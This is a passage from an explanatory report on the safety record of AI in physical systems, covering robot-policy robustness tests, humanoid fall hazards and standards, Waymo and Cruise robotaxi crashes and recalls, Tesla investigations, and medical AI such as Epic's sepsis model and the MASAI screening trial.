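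Good scores on reworded instructions can be misleading too. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one of the four groups of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original item. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same movements from the instruction "xxx" as from the real one. The models had apparently learned to recognise the scene and repeat the movement that went with it, so it would be unwise to rely on telling such a robot to stop.

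A newer test, in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers faults in the robot as well as changes in the scene. Seven models faced 22 disturbances at three strengths, for 93,800 runs in total, including undisturbed ones. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent without disturbances to 39.7–62.7 percent with them. The best model, π0.5, dropped from 97 to 62.7 percent.

Blocking part of the camera's view reduced performance the most, leaving the models with an average of 33 percent of their normal success rate. The average was 48 percent with delayed commands and 70 percent with dropped commands, so late movements were more harmful than missing ones. Performance sometimes dropped suddenly as a disturbance grew stronger. π0.5 kept 67 percent of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 36 percent with medium blur and 0.5 percent with strong blur, while another model, TBD-VLA, stayed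 near 68 percent at all three levels. The two models had almost the same score on undisturbed tasks, so those scores could not have predicted the difference. Each run included only one disturbance, so the test does not show what happens when disturbances such as blur and delay occur together.

All of these tests took place in simulation and counted unfinished tasks rather than dangerous movements, so their results can't be converted into an injury rate. Failing to pick up a bottle usually hurts nobody, and a robot may hit someone with its elbow while completing the task. The tests do show that a vision-language-action model should not be the component that keeps people safe. An arm that closes its gripper where an object used to be may close it on a hand, so a separate force limit or scanner has to prevent the injury.

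### Why cutting the power may not be safe

Separate protection works well for a fixed arm because it has a simple safe state. The safety system cuts the power, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to adjust its balance continuously, so it falls over when the power goes off. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, and Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warned that one could "fall over and crush you".

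If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second, seven times the speed of the arm in the separation example. From a lean of five degrees, the fall would take a little over a second, long enough for a person to walk two metres and end up underneath. People must therefore stay clear of both the robot's hands and the area where it could land.

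A humanoid may instead have to stop by standing still, kneeling or lowering itself to the floor, and each of these requires working motors, sensors and balance software. This makes the balance controller part of the safety function, even if developers trained it by reinforcement learning.

Manufacturers are trying several approaches. Neura Robotics told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Nvidia's Amit Goel said this "safety brain" needs to communicate often with the software that does the work. More communication may prevent unnecessary stops, but it makes it harder to show that a fault in one system cannot affect the other. Agility, an Oregon manufacturer, uses the traditional solution at an auto-parts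 factory, where its robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

No published ISO standard yet covers these machines. ISO 10218-2 does not cover mobility on moving platforms, medical uses, consumer products or places open to the public (ISO, 2025). According to the proposal for a new standard, reproduced in MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, and those for service robots do not apply to industrial settings. The proposal also states that balancing robots were already in use.

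The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs or wheels they have. ISO lists it as a committee draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028 (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*). Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives the same schedule, three years from July 2025, in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

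Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities launched a programme in June 2026 to put humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. The standards proposed for 2028 include safety standards, but most of the robots in the programme could be at work before those exist.

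### Has AI caused robot injuries?

When a robot that uses AI injures someone, the AI may not be the cause. Suppose an arm strikes a technician who has entered the fenced area to clear a jam. If the gate switch failed, the conventional controls were at fault. If the technician had bypassed the switch, the cause was access to a moving machine. A trained model would be a cause if it chose the movement and nothing else was in place to stop it. Investigators need a record of the commands, the sensor readings and the state of each safety function to distinguish these cases.

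The public evidence on humanoids falls well short of that. Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. Mint also mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree H1 that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. Reports attributed that incident to a malfunction. These accounts are too brief to tell whether a trained model, a conventional controller, a broken part or a human operator was responsible.

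Yang and colleagues also cite a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI. He alleged that the company's humanoid robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. This is an allegation about what the robots can do, not a finding or a report of an injury.

The absence of known serious injuries is still weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work close to people and some of those in factories are behind barriers. If 10,000 humanoids each worked 2,000 hours beside people, with no barrier between them, and seriously injured no one, the rule of three would put the rate below about one serious injury in 6.7 million hours, provided every injury was reported.

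## What has automated transport shown in service?

Robotaxis provide far more evidence than humanoids, because thousands of them already drive on public roads. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most detailed record. Its cars operate at Level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, against about 58 for human drivers, or 95 percent fewer. The cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag opened.

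The first percentage is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. That count gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the long-run average over that distance. If the human figure is exact, the reduction is then between 85 and 99 percent. For crashes with any injury, of which there were about 183, the same method gives a range of 79 to 85 percent.

The reduction varies by type of crash.

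| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used US federal crash reports to compare automated vehicles from all operators with human-driven ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Abrupt braking could contribute, although Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

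In 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed version of Waymo's comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles and was written by a team led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano. In its summary, Waymo reports similar results, including 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo takes its benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the injury benchmark. It uses an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82.

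Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles could distort the comparison more. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi company that compared its own crashes per mile with the one-in-200 rate would look twice as dangerous as it should, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

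The average driver is also easier to beat than a sober, attentive one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. There are no good data on how far sober drivers travel, but insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

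The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. According to Jang, its researchers found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82 percent reduction for injuries, because many police-reported crashes injure nobody.

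Jang also found that empty cars skew injury comparisons, because about half of the driverless cars in the crash reports had nobody inside to hurt. In his comparison, someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when he counted only cars with passengers, so empty seats explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes with injuries, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

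These results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that even a per-mile comparison is valid only if the roads, geography and operating domain match. None of Waymo's five cities in the comparison gets much snow. The total also combines every software version since the service began, so it provides only indirect evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions.

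### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths, which it counts with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would still fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated it would need. With one death, the 95 percent upper limit on its death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for a service that drives mostly on city streets.

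The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the two usually have similar causes, but a rare and especially deadly kind of crash is still possible. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the results come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

### Five recalls in a year

Waymo's crash figures stayed good, but the company repeatedly had to correct how its cars behaved in particular situations. A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a defective product, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update.

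| Recall | Triggering condition | Known incidents | Injuries | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | School bus stopped with red lights flashing or stop arm out | 25 in Austin and Atlanta | None | Over 3,000 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Standing water on a faster road | One, on 20 April | None | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | At least 13 | None reported | 3,871 | No freeway driving until a software update |
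| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | Several | None | Not stated | Still in development |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | One collision | Not stated | Not stated | Software update |

The school-bus failures were the most alarming, because the law requires drivers to stop so that children can cross. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped, then drove on. The Austin school district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to KIOS' *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo said in December 2025 that nobody had been hurt.

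In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also examining the cars' behaviour around school buses, according to Engadget. The number of reports could have risen even if the update had improved the cars, because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly and school districts had started looking for violations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

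The flood recall followed one incident in which an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated a defect rate of 100 percent, as expected when every car runs the same software. Waymo could also restrict the whole fleet quickly, and every affected car had an interim update by the end of the same day. A carmaker that needed owners to bring their cars to a garage would have taken months.

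Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* lists six such incidents in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Freeway trips resumed in late July after an update improved scene recognition and routing, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again a little over three months later.

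The recall over hand signals involved a Waymo car that was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision. The system could evidently interpret a hand signal, but failed when the signal was hidden partway through. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

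Some remedies narrow the cars' operating domain, for example by keeping them off freeways or away from floods, and engineers can check fairly easily whether the cars stay within it. Others change how the cars behave inside that domain, for example by teaching them to recognise a construction zone or respond properly to a bus. These changes are much harder to verify, and they include all the fixes now in doubt.

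### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. These incidents led the California Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

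The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order restricts Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

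The ban was still in force on 20 November, and Waymo had not finished its remedy for closed lanes. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no timetable.

### How can the cars be safer on average and still fail repeatedly?

The crash figures can miss safety problems that lead to recalls. Passing a school bus while a child is in the road does not affect the injury rate unless the car hits someone. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it would exclude freeway incidents even if they caused injuries.

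Even a fault that hurt people could have little effect on the total. If failures in floods had caused ten more serious crashes over the same 271 million miles, Waymo would have had 13 instead of 3, still 78 percent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Riders would be in serious danger during a storm even though they were safer than average overall.

Automated cars also fail for different reasons than human drivers do. Speeding, alcohol and distraction contribute to many human crashes, and a car that obeys the speed limit and constantly monitors the road avoids a large share of them. Most of the recalls involve temporary changes to the normal rules of the road, such as a row of cones or an officer's raised hand. Waymo reports that its fleet drove over 4 million miles a week in March 2026. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a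 week, while a person driving 13,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 77 years.

An annual survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services has estimated that human drivers in the US also pass stopped school buses illegally, tens of millions of times a year. Without failure rates per bus encountered for both groups, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars handle buses better or worse than people do. But Waymo's cars share software, so a failed fix leaves the same fault in all of them, whereas a ticket corrects only one driver.

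How well an automated car handled a crash depends on the human driver it is compared with. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed, but a full comparison would also include whether a careful driver would already have been going slower near a school. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

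### Cruise, October 2023

A car can also be dangerous after a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic is usually the safer response. As with a falling humanoid, the safe state depended on the situation, so the car's rule for stopping safely, though sensible, relied on a correct judgment of what had just happened.

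California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not clearly told regulators about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars so they would stay still after similar crashes, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

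Cruise also listed a remote operator for its driverless cars in federal reports, while Waymo listed none. Jang found that a researcher who searched the 2021–2024 reports for crashes with no operator would get 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined, and so would miss most of Cruise's driverless record.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

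Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut caused so many requests that the workers fell behind, and the cars waited for answers. Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

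This kind of support can fail suddenly when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. About 17 workers can keep up if they are always busy. If a power cut makes every car ask ten questions an hour, the company needs about 170 workers, and with fewer the queue keeps growing. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem. Emergency vehicles most need clear roads during such a power cut, so a grid failure can disrupt transport and then emergency services.

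### Tesla's evidence is harder to read

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for privately owned cars. Both are Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise at all times, so their crash record measures the software and the driver together, as with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

NHTSA finished its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. Crashes continued after the recall, so NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It later did the same for Waymo's school-bus fix.

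In October 2024, the agency began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, such as sun glare and fog, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. Fox Business reports that Tesla has stopped using Autopilot terms in its marketing in California to avoid losing its licence there.

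Tesla reports many more miles between crashes with its software in use than for the average US car. But drivers have used Autopilot mainly on highways, where all cars crash less often per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Drivers also take over when the software has trouble, which prevents some of the crashes its mistakes would cause. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could stop it. It withheld the descriptions in its early federal crash reports as confidential. This evidence doesn't show whether Tesla's software, driving without supervision, is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

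### Aviation and rail keep trained models away from the controls

Aircraft and trains have used automatic control for decades, mostly without machine learning. An airliner's autopilot follows rules and equations that engineers wrote, reviewed and tested. Airlines use machine learning to predict when parts will wear out, find damage in pictures of engines and forecast delays. In 2020, Airbus completed tests in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using image recognition, but this was a research project with pilots on board. The first machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent systems until later.

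A newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, comes closer to machine learning. Its developers computed the best advice for a vast number of possible aircraft encounters and stored the results in a table. During a flight, the system looks up the situation and tells the pilot to climb or descend. The table comes from a mathematical model of how aircraft move, not from training examples. Engineers can inspect its entries and test them in millions of simulated encounters before anyone flies with it.

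Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, including on Line 14 in Paris since 1998. They can rely on conventional signalling because it tracks each train's position and stops any train that gets too close to another. Barriers and platform doors keep people off the track, so the trains don't need a system for recognising people. Railways also use trained models to examine pictures of the track and predict faults in doors and switches, and staff can check the results before acting.

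An open railway has no such barriers along most of its length, and signalling cannot detect a person or a fallen tree on the line. The German research project safe.trAIn studied how to make a safety case for image recognition that would detect such obstacles from driverless regional trains. A train braking from 160 km/h at 1 metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre to stop, so its cameras would have to recognise a person at that distance in any weather. Human drivers often can't stop in time either, which makes it harder to decide how well the cameras must perform.

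## What have AI devices shown in medicine?

Medicine uses image recognition much as railways do, to find things for staff to check. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised its first two AI devices, both for cervical cancer screening. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 by February 2026, about double the total through 2022. Many analyse scans. Others predict which patients are about to become seriously ill, or help surgeons navigate a patient's anatomy.

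### Benefit, missed cases and false alarms

A medical AI has to do patients more good than harm, and accuracy alone doesn't show that it does. Finding more tumours doesn't help patients if the extra ones would never have caused symptoms, or if doctors would have found them in time anyway. Doctors also need to know how often the AI misses cases and raises false alarms. Those rates have to stay acceptable across hospitals with different patients, equipment and record-keeping.

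A detector's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that it flags, so a detector with 60 percent sensitivity misses 40 percent of them. Its specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag. Many studies instead report a single figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, but a hospital has to pick one. The review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends reporting the sensitivity, and the share of alarms that are correct, at thresholds doctors would use.

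### Four false alarms for every correct one

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of US hospitals run software that looks for sepsis in patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that one such model had a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 96 percent at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, where 1.8 percent of visits involved sepsis. For 10,000 visits, these rates give the following results:

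| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 108 | 393 | 501 |
| No alarm | 72 | 9,427 | 9,499 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

Only 108 of the 501 alarms are correct, or about 22 percent. (The published figure is 20 percent, because the inputs here are rounded.) The model wrongly flags just 4 percent of patients without sepsis, but there are 55 times as many of them as patients with it. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease,

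share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, 79 percent of alarms would be correct on a ward where one patient in five had sepsis, compared with 1.5 percent where one in 1,000 had it. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases.

A false alarm about sepsis is less disruptive than an emergency stop in a factory, because a nurse or doctor can examine the patient and move on. But each check takes time from other patients, some lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and staff who see four wrong alarms for every correct one may start to ignore them all.

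### The first Epic sepsis model

The model at MetroHealth comes from Epic Systems. In 2021, 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's health-records software. Epic released an earlier version of the model in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted that version by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

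The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The sepsis prediction model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold studied, it raised alarms on 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

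Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in federal quality measures and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well because it usually means a doctor already suspects an infection, but an alarm based on that order gives the doctor no new information. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins.

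One hospital's result may not have been typical. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model in outside studies, so it was slightly worse than guessing in one place and good in another. Hospitals that installed it without testing it on their own patients couldn't have known how well it would work.

### The second version

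Epic released a new model in 2022. It addressed the earlier criticisms of the method, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still ran the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using the scores it produced in routine use. For each health system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60 percent of cases.

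| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0–100) that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis meets the definition | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

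The new model outperformed the original at all four sites, where the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and only 7 to 14 percent of its alarms were correct. The new model's median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis, so its alarms didn't merely repeat what staff had already noticed.

Using one hospital's alarm threshold at another can be dangerous. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss well over 40 percent of its sepsis cases. The model performed worse in Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only large specialist hospitals. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than an infection they arrive with. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

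The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60 to 42 percent, although many may have been so obviously ill that no alarm was needed.

Repeated alarms add to the workload. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alarms for eight hours after the first would substantially reduce the total, but would not make the remaining alarms more accurate.

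The AI may also have influenced the data used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alarm can prompt staff to do both, which makes the alarm more likely to count as correct. If nobody treated a patient's sepsis, the study recorded no sepsis and counted any alarm for that patient as false. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, so the AI's influence on the data was probably small. The study did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

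### Randomised trials

Researchers test whether an AI helps patients by randomly assigning people to care with or without it. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the AI and how staff used it.

Yasir Tarabichi, who co-wrote the 2026 study, had earlier led such a trial of sepsis alarms in MetroHealth's emergency department, using Epic's first model. It covered 598 patients the model had flagged. For about half, clinicians could see the alarm and a pharmacist also received it. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The model had a poor record elsewhere, but it was evidently useful in a department that had organised a response to its alarms. The trial was small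 and at one hospital, so it doesn't show that the same model would have helped in Michigan.

The largest trial of AI in breast screening, MASAI, randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

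| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group and found 29 percent more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared within two years of a clear screening, since these include the ones that screening missed. That number was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, as the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The result still met the trial's standard that AI be no more than 20 percent worse.

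The table also shows why a higher detection rate doesn't by itself prove a benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that would have surfaced after the two years ended, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, and treating them would hurt the patient without any benefit. Longer follow-up can help separate the two. The trial used one AI product with experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden, and it couldn't show whether radiologists gradually lose skill when they rely on software.

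A trial in Taiwan tested whether AI alerts could reduce deaths. It randomised 39 doctors with almost 16,000 patients, and an AI analysed the patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Doctors in one group received an alert when the AI predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The confidence interval only just excluded no effect, so the trial needs repeating, but its result is much stronger evidence of benefit than an AUC.

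### 182 recalls of 60 devices

Most AI devices reach the US market without trials like these, because the FDA can clear a device based on its similarity to an earlier one. Recalls show some of the problems that emerge afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent).

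Each of the 182 recalls is a pairing of an FDA recall number with a device, so one number that covered four devices would count as four recalls. A single fault could also produce several recall numbers. The 182 recalls therefore represent fewer than 182 separate faults.

Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls by the causes manufacturers gave. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109, delays or loss of function for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13. These categories describe what went wrong for the user, not which component was responsible. A scanner could give a wrong measurement because of its trained model, a conventional program or a badly calibrated sensor, and all three would count as measurement errors. The study therefore doesn't measure how many recalls the AI caused.

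Only about 3 percent of AI devices had a recall within a year of clearance, but these early recalls made up 43 percent of all the recalls. That is about double the share for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were new. The study ended before a device cleared in 2023 could reach its fifth year, for example, so it missed later recalls of such devices, which raises the share of early ones.

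Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. That would support requiring trials before clearance, but a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found much weaker evidence for the link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Its best estimate was that devices missing information about clinical studies had a 39 percent higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from a 16 percent reduction to a 3.5-fold increase.

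Recall counts can also understate problems. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and an AI that misses cases may never be recalled if nobody notices. Researchers found the first Epic model's failures by going back through patients' records.

### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons operate inside the sinuses. It tracks their instruments and shows the position on a scan of the patient's head, which matters because the brain and the main arteries that supply it are close by. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

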